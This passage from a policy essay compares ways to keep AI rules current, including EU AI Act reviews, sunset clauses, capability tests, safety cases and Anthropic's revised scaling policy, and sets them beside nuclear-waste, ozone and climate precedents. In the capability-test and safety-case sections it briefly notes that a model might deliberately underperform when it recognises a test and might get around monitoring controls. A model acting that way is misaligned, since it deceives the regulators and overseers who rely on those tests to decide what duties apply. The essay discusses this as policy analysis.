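Only the third would necessarily cover the compute threshold. If training efficiency triples every year, it grows 81-fold in four years, and if it rises sixfold every year, it grows about 1,300-fold. If fear of advanced AI had crowded out concern for present harms when legislators wrote this article, we would expect them to have required a review of the threshold every year and let the hiring rules go four years without one.

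The first annual review missed its August 2025 deadline, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. The European Commission finished it in May 2026. For its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials asked member states for their views and reviewed 3,791 incidents from an international database, reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or already covered by other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look.

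Most of the governments that replied saw no need to change either list. They usually said the rules had barely started, so nobody could yet tell what was missing. The high-risk duties hadn't begun. The Omnibus has since postponed those duties but not the reviews. The duties for AI in products will now begin on 2 August 2028, the day the first four-yearly report is due. Officials will have about eight months' experience of the hiring rules by then.

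The review did find one gap. The Act's ban on manipulative AI didn't cover software that makes sexual deepfakes, because the software doesn't manipulate the victim into doing anything. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban two months after the review. Its explanation of the change mentions the duty to review the list, but lawmakers had been pressing for a ban since at least March, before the review confirmed the gap.

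The review was also designed to find harms that had already happened, and officials set aside incidents in which the risk was still hypothetical. That is sensible for deciding whether a hiring tool discriminates, but a review like this would detect loss of control only after it had begun.

The Commission can act on its findings by changing the list of high-risk uses itself. It can add a use that falls in one of eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. Only new legislation can change the list of banned practices.

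### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators vote to keep it. Under the AI Act's tacit renewal, by contrast, the Commission's powers continue if nobody votes. The default matters a great deal in a legislature that struggles to pass laws.

In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. A law with a sunset clause needs a second vote to survive, so opponents can end it by blocking renewal. A ten-year law on frontier AI could lapse in the same way if there were few accidents in its final year.

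Temporary rules can also last well past their original end date. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism until the end of 2005. Property owners and insurers liked the arrangement, and Congress has extended it four times, most recently to the end of 2027. The same could happen to the three-year freeze on state AI laws that Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June 2026. The companies that benefited would have a strong reason to ask for another three years, and job applicants who lost a protection would probably be less organised.

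Sunset clauses therefore suit rules whose beneficiaries can defend them. They are a poor way to protect people who don't know they need the rule, including people not yet born.

### Duties that depend on a test

A rule can also refer to what a model can do. For example, it could require stronger security for any model that can break into a well-defended network without help. Such a trigger doesn't go out of date as training gets cheaper, and it applies to small models as well as large ones. The AI Act already has a general version, in which a model can qualify as a systemic risk because of capabilities that officials assess with "indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission's *Recital 111* says such measures should supplement the compute threshold.

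The rule then depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose the duty applies to any model that succeeds in more than half its attempts at a break-in, and the developer runs 20 attempts. In about a quarter of such tests, a model with a true success rate of 60% would succeed in half its attempts or fewer and so escape the duty. With 200 attempts, that would happen less than 1% of the time. But each attempt may take a lot of computing and expert time, and a developer that wants to avoid the duty has little reason to run more.

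More attempts don't help if the test underestimates the model every time. Testers might give the model poor tools, and a user might find better ones a month after release. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do worse on purpose. Someone other than the developer should therefore run at least some of the tests, and repeat them after release.

A compute threshold gives less information than a test, but regulators can apply it before training starts because companies plan large runs well in advance. Regulators can make up for some of the weaknesses of each by using the threshold to decide which models to test first and the tests to decide which duties apply.

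### Making the developer prove it

A safety case reverses the burden of proof. The developer has to give a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, and can't go ahead until someone accepts that argument. A rule requiring a safety case doesn't need to specify a technology or a number, so it can stay the same for decades while the arguments change.

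Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. In a 2024 paper, the AI researcher Joshua Clymer and co-authors described four arguments that an AI developer could make:

- The system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
- It might be capable, but controls such as monitoring would stop it.
- It could get around the controls, but it can be trusted not to.
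- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

The first argument is the easiest to support, but it stops holding as models improve. A developer that relied on it for last year's model would have to find another argument for this year's, or stop. The third is much harder to support, because a model that behaves well in every test might still behave badly when the stakes are real.

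Safety cases fail when the people who write them already assume the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had left many of the hazards they listed unresolved. An AI company under pressure to release a model could easily make the same mistake, and a regulator with ten engineers might not notice.

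California's SB 53 requires much less. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what large developers disclose about catastrophic risks. A developer could comply by accurately describing weak precautions.

### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

Anthropic was the first large AI company to tie its own conduct to capability triggers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to gain one of those abilities and the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause.

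Promises like this are easier to make than to keep. Anthropic gave up nothing when it made the pledge, because no model was close to the higher levels. A pause would become a real sacrifice only once the company had a powerful model, large customers and rivals close behind, and Anthropic could rewrite the policy at any time. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to exclude threats from some of the most capable insiders.

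The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when a new version of the policy dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead.

Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone wouldn't make anyone safer. If careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company also said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

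The argument about rivals is reasonable, but it was almost as true in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong competitors. The biggest change was how much Anthropic stood to lose by keeping its promise. The argument is at least consistent with Amodei's call in September 2026 for companies to coordinate. If a pause works only when everyone joins, a single company's pledge isn't enough, and people who relied on it as a substitute for law were mistaken.

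California's law gives such policies limited force. A large developer has to follow the policy it publishes, and if it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking its policy, but not for loosening the policy before doing something the old version prohibited.

### Whether flexible rules get weaker

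The main objection to all these devices is that every chance to update a rule can also be used to weaken it. Companies can afford to send lobbyists to every review, while a charity that represents job applicants may be able to attend only one in three. On this view, legislators should write firm rules and leave them alone.

The Omnibus postponed the hiring rules before they had protected anyone, which seems to support the objection. The delay also widened an exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for use by public authorities. Vendors therefore have 16 more months to sell hiring tools that may never need a bias check. But the delay came from an ordinary amending law, not a review clause, and the EU could have amended even a rigid statute the same way. The delay didn't satisfy people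 who thought the Act too strict either. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time.

American drug regulation is a better test because it has a fixed cycle. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's work, under a law that Congress must renew every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the industry over targets such as how quickly it will review new drugs. This is roughly what the objection predicts, as the companies regularly help set the terms and the deadline puts pressure on everyone else. Yet after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to cause heart attacks, legislators used the 2007 renewal, which had to pass, to give the agency new powers to order safety studies and warnings for drugs already on sale.

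Air pollution rules give more encouraging evidence. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency is often late, but it cut the yearly limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. Industry fought these cuts and failed to stop them, so frequent reviews didn't guarantee that it would win. The law helped by requiring the agency to base the standards on health, without considering the cost of meeting them, and by letting campaigners sue when the agency misses a deadline.

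These few prominent cases suggest that the outcome depends less on how often a rule comes up for review than on what the reviewer has to show and who can force a decision, though someone could pick other cases in which reviews did nothing. The EU's list of high-risk uses does fairly well on what the reviewer has to show, because the Commission can't remove hiring software from it without showing that people would remain as well protected.

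The compute threshold has no such safeguard. The Commission could raise it tenfold without having to show that the models this exempts from the duties are safe, and a government protecting its own AI companies might want it to. Legislators could require the Commission to show this, and to publish each year either a new threshold or its reasons for keeping the old one.

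## Rules and institutions outside AI with horizons of decades or longer

The EU has to review its AI Act every few years, while an American rule on nuclear waste covers the next million years. That rule is one of several attempts by governments to protect people who won't be born for decades or longer. A treaty protects the ozone layer, British law caps greenhouse gas emissions years in advance, and a few countries have appointed officials to represent future generations. Some of these efforts also helped people alive at the time, while others cost them money.

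### A radiation limit for the next million years

In 1982 Congress made the federal government responsible for burying spent fuel from nuclear reactors. In 1987 Congress told officials to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to write a safety standard for the site, and a 1992 law required it to base the standard on the findings of the National Academy of Sciences.

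The EPA's 2001 standard limited radiation from the waste for 10,000 years and set no limit after that. During those 10,000 years, a person living near the site could receive no more than 15 millirem a year from the waste. Discover's *EPA Sets Radiation Limit for Nevadans Living 1 Million Years From Now* compares that dose to one ordinary X-ray.

Some of the waste lasts far longer than that. Neptunium-237 has a half-life of just over two million years, so 99.7% of it would remain when the standard expired, and about 72% after a million years. The metal containers would corrode much sooner. The Academy had found that the greatest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, and that scientists could assess the site about a million years ahead because its geology would stay stable for that long.

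The EPA thought forecasts that long were too uncertain to regulate by, and pointed out that its other rules on hazardous waste used 10,000 years. The Department of Energy, which would run the site, called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable". In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 10,000-year limit because Congress had told the EPA to follow the Academy and the EPA hadn't done so. The court didn't rule that 10,000 years was unsafe or unfair to later generations.

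Future people can't sue, so the environmental groups that challenged the standard alongside Nevada had to show that it harmed someone alive. The D.C. Circuit relied on Ed Goedhart, a member of two of the groups, who lived 18 miles from the mountain. Radiation might not reach his community for thousands of years, but the court held that a plan to bury 70,000 tonnes of waste nearby was enough of an injury. People in the distant future gained a protection because someone alive wanted it too. A law on AI could likewise let people who live with a risk today challenge a regulator over the risk's long-run effects.

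EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a 100-millirem limit from then until a million years after burial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, the federal government had never before tried to regulate public health so far ahead.

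The EPA made such a forecast possible by simplifying its assumptions about the future. The rule protects a hypothetical person with the habits of people who live in the area now. Analysts assume that the climate and geology will change but that society, technology and human biology will stay the same. They can ignore any event with less than a one in 100 million chance of happening each year, though an event just under that limit has about a 1% chance of happening over a million years.

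The later limit is nearly seven times as high as the earlier one. The EPA justified the difference by citing uncertainty, and denied that later people would get less protection. It ran a simplified model of a site that just met the 15-millirem limit at year 10,000 and found that the spread of likely doses had widened about a hundredfold by the time of the peak. It argued that differences between low doses so far ahead mean very little. Uncertainty could also be a reason for a stricter limit, though 100 millirem is a limit that many governments use for the public today, and the EPA had first proposed 350. Even the looser limit protects distant people far better than discounting would, since a rate of 0.5% a year makes almost any harm 10,000 years away negligible.

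### Why the repository never opened

The project stalled for reasons other than the million-year standard. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff found that the repository would meet all the applicable standards, although the government still lacked some of the land and water rights. Nevada opposed the site, the Obama administration halted work on it, and Congress has provided no new money since fiscal year 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse* reports that licensing is suspended and there is no opening date.

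About 99,000 tonnes of spent nuclear fuel sat at power plants in May 2026, and the total grows by roughly 2,200 tonnes a year. That July the Department of Energy chose five states as finalists to host new nuclear campuses, some of which could store or bury the waste. A spokesperson said Congress would probably have to change the clause that makes Yucca Mountain the only candidate, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*.

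People alive now have paid for a nuclear waste repository that they don't have. Utilities and their customers paid disposal fees until 2014, and the fund held $52.2 billion in September 2024. The US government had promised to start taking the spent fuel by 1998. Bowen and Ponangi (2026) report in *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors* that the government expected in 2024 to owe another $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion in damages for breaking that promise.

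The government has since reduced what it will owe if it breaks its promise again. Under the contract for new reactors, it doesn't have to finish collecting the fuel until ten years after a reactor's licence expires, which is 70 years after opening for a typical reactor that runs for 60. If it misses that deadline, it owes at most $5 million a year in 2008 dollars, and Bowen and Ponangi think it may owe nothing if Congress hasn't provided the money. So after setting a radiation limit for people a million years away, officials signed contracts that let the government leave the waste for their grandchildren's generation to deal with.

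Other countries have done better than the United States at storing nuclear waste. In Science News' *A Supreme Court ruling on nuclear waste spotlights U.S. storage woes*, the geologist Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts the United States at "the back of the pack." Finland has built a deep repository in a municipality whose council agreed to host it. American officials still sometimes propose sites without first getting local agreement. This year West Virginia offered a quarry near Harpers Ferry, and residents learned about it only afterwards. After they objected, the governor withdrew the state from consideration.

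AI regulators can learn from the case that a strict standard has no effect if nobody will fund the institution that has to apply it. The EPA's method is less applicable to AI. The EPA could assume that society and technology would stay constant because rock and neptunium will behave the same way whatever people invent. With AI, changes in technology and society are the source of the danger, so a forecast without them would omit nearly everything that matters. The EPA wrote that its rule shouldn't serve as a precedent for other regulatory situations.

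### A treaty that got stricter

The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising into the stratosphere and could destroy the ozone there. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

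That would not have been enough, but the treaty provided for its own revision. Expert panels report at least every four years on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. Governments can then tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to agree unanimously, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The new limit binds every member about six months later without ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

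They soon used this procedure. In 1990 they changed the 50% cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Developing countries got ten more years and a fund to help pay for new equipment. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and a 2016 amendment limits those too.

Ozone recovery takes much longer than regulation because CFCs break down slowly. A molecule of CFC-12 lasts about a century on average, so roughly 60% of the CFC-12 in the air when emissions stop is still there 50 years later. The panels' 2022 assessment forecast that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

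Anyone with the right instruments can also check whether countries comply. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although production should have ended in 2010. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government promised to crack down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

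Most people alive during the phase-out of CFCs gained from it. The EPA estimated in 2020 that the Montreal Protocol would prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Many of those people were already adults in 1987. Substitutes also cost less than industry had feared.

The CFC phase-out did raise costs for some asthma patients. Their inhalers used CFCs as a propellant, and when the United States banned the cheap generic versions at the end of 2008, only patented replacements were left. Anupam Jena and colleagues found that privately insured patients' average out-of-pocket cost rose from about $14 a prescription in 2004 to $25 after the ban. Inhalers used a tiny share of the world's CFCs, so regulators could have waited for generic replacements and still protected the ozone layer almost as well.

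In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel on AI, similar to the Montreal Protocol's panels, with 40 experts who report once a year. But no treaty limits AI, so governments have no limits to tighten in response to the panel's findings. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fear that AI could cause human extinction, proposed a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow a technical body to revise that limit. The ban would cover models that companies already sell, so governments would have to give up a lot at the outset, whereas those that signed the Montreal Protocol started with a modest cut.

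### Britain's carbon budgets

Under the Climate Change Act of 2008, the British government must set a limit on the country's greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period. It sets each carbon budget about 12 years before the period starts, so that companies can plan. In 2021, ministers agreed on the budget for 2033–37. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends each limit and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers can reject its advice, but they have to publish their reasons.

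Britain has met all three of the budgets that have ended.

| Period | Limit (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Emissions counted | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | 2,982 | 1% |
| 2013–17 | 2,782 | 2,398 | 14% |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | 2,153 | 15% |

Policy was only partly responsible for the fall in emissions. A carbon tax helped move power companies from coal to gas and wind, but the financial crisis and the pandemic also cut emissions. The committee said that changes in how Britain accounted for European emissions trading had made the second budget easier to meet. Later budgets are much tighter, and in 2024 the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target.

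A disadvantage of setting limits so early is that a minister can take credit now for agreeing to a strict budget for the late 2030s and leave the hard decisions to a successor. Parliament tried to prevent this by requiring the government to publish a plan for meeting each budget. Campaigners have used that duty in court, and in 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled the government's plans unlawful because they didn't show well enough how it would meet its targets. The judges could order ministers to write a better plan, but they couldn't make them take specific measures, such as building a wind farm.

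The Act passed almost unanimously under a Labour government and survived 14 years of Conservative-led governments. That agreement has since broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party returned to power.

Her complaint was largely about what the policy costs people now. Levies on electricity bills have helped pay for wind and solar power, and they take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones. People also gained from cleaner air as coal plants closed, the last in September 2024. The budgets limit total emissions and leave ministers to decide who pays. In 2013, for example, ministers who wanted lower energy bills cut back a scheme that paid for home insulation. The insulation would have reduced emissions, and families who missed out on it paid more for heating when gas prices soared in 2022.

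An equivalent budget for AI would need something to count. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet about as much whichever factory emits it. But each computing operation used in training produces more capability every year, so a limit on total computation would allow more capable systems by the time it applied than when it was set. A government that set such a limit in 2014 for the years from 2026 would have done so three years before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

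The committee is easier to copy than the budgets. An Act of Parliament sets its duties, so a minister who dislikes its reports can't tell it to stop covering a subject. The AI Security Institute has no such protection, and the government could end its work on bias by announcing a new focus. A body with a legal duty to report every year on both present harms and long-run risks would be harder to redirect. Its reports would also show whether work on one was displacing work on the other.

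### Officials who speak for future people

Several governments have tried giving future people a representative of their own.

| Body | Powers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations (2001) | Demand information from ministries, comment on bills and ask for time to do so | Parliament appointed no successor in 2006 and abolished the office in 2010 |
| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations (2008) | Investigate complaints, demand documents and go to court over environmental decisions | Since 2012, a deputy to the general ombudsman with weaker powers |
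| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner (2016) | Review public bodies and make recommendations, which they must follow unless they have a good reason not to | A second commissioner took over in 2023 |
| UN Declaration on Future Generations (2024) | None, since it is a statement of commitments and isn't legally binding | Governments plan to review progress in 2028 |

The two offices that could obstruct a government did not last in their original form. Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could delay a bill by asking for time to study it. Some members of parliament thought this gave an unelected official too much influence, and after the 2006 election they left the post empty. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won a large majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution that replaced four separate ombudsmen with one.

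The Welsh commissioner can't block anything, which may explain why the office still exists. But Labour also led the Welsh government throughout the commissioner's first decade, so for most of its existence the office faced no hostile successor government. Three cases are too few to show that weak powers help an office survive, but they suggest that politicians are more willing to tolerate an office that advises them about the future than one that can delay them.

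Advice can still matter. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. An official inquiry had recommended building it, but Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, had argued that it would harm future generations. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, gave the road's cost and environmental damage as his reasons, so he might have cancelled it without her advice. Drivers still queue on the old road as a result, but people who would have lived next to the new one are better off.

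Much of these offices' work benefits people alive today. Many of the complaints that Hungary's commissioner investigated came from residents worried about noise, pollution or a planned building near their homes. The goals in Wales's Act include better health and more equality, which people can enjoy within their lifetimes. This makes it hard to accuse the offices of neglecting the present, but it also means they have little to do with the distant future as longtermists understand it.

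Broad goals are also hard to enforce. In 2019 campaigners tried to use the Welsh Act to stop their council from closing a school. A High Court judge refused permission for the case because the Act's duties were too general for individuals to rely on. By contrast, the challenge to the Yucca Mountain standard succeeded because the 1992 law specified whose findings the EPA had to follow. An official who represented future people in AI policy would probably achieve more with one specific right, such as access to developers' safety tests, than with a general duty to consider posterity.

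### Three ways in which AI is harder

Governments took decades to deal with the ozone layer, and they had time because the damage built up slowly. Reports every four years were frequent enough for a gas that stays in the atmosphere for a century. If the shorter forecasts for AI are right, models could go from clearly safe to not clearly safe between one four-yearly report and the next. The UN's annual reports would help only if governments had already agreed on how to respond to worrying findings. Some AI laws with built-in triggers try to settle this in advance.

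The physical hazards also change at predictable rates. Physicists can calculate how much neptunium will be left in the year 500,000, and chemists know roughly when the CFCs will be gone. Nobody can make such a forecast for an AI model. Once a model's weights are published, copies can last indefinitely, and people may make it more dangerous by giving it better tools. It could also become less dangerous, for example if software companies fix the flaws it can exploit. Regular checks make more sense than fixed dates for a rule about that model, because a regulator can't say when the rule will stop being needed.

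AI does share one advantage with the ozone problem. A few large companies make the product, so regulators have few firms to watch. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, resisted controls for years but backed an international limit in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making them. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes.

Unlike DuPont, OpenAI and Anthropic have no safer product to sell in place of advanced AI, which is nearly their whole business. They can also afford to fight rules they dislike, as the spending on the 2026 midterms showed. Governments could make restraint less costly by buying safety research from these companies or by holding every competitor to the same limits. DuPont also wanted common limits, and preferred an international agreement to American rules that its foreign rivals could ignore. Amodei asked for something close to this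 when he called on the industry to slow down together.
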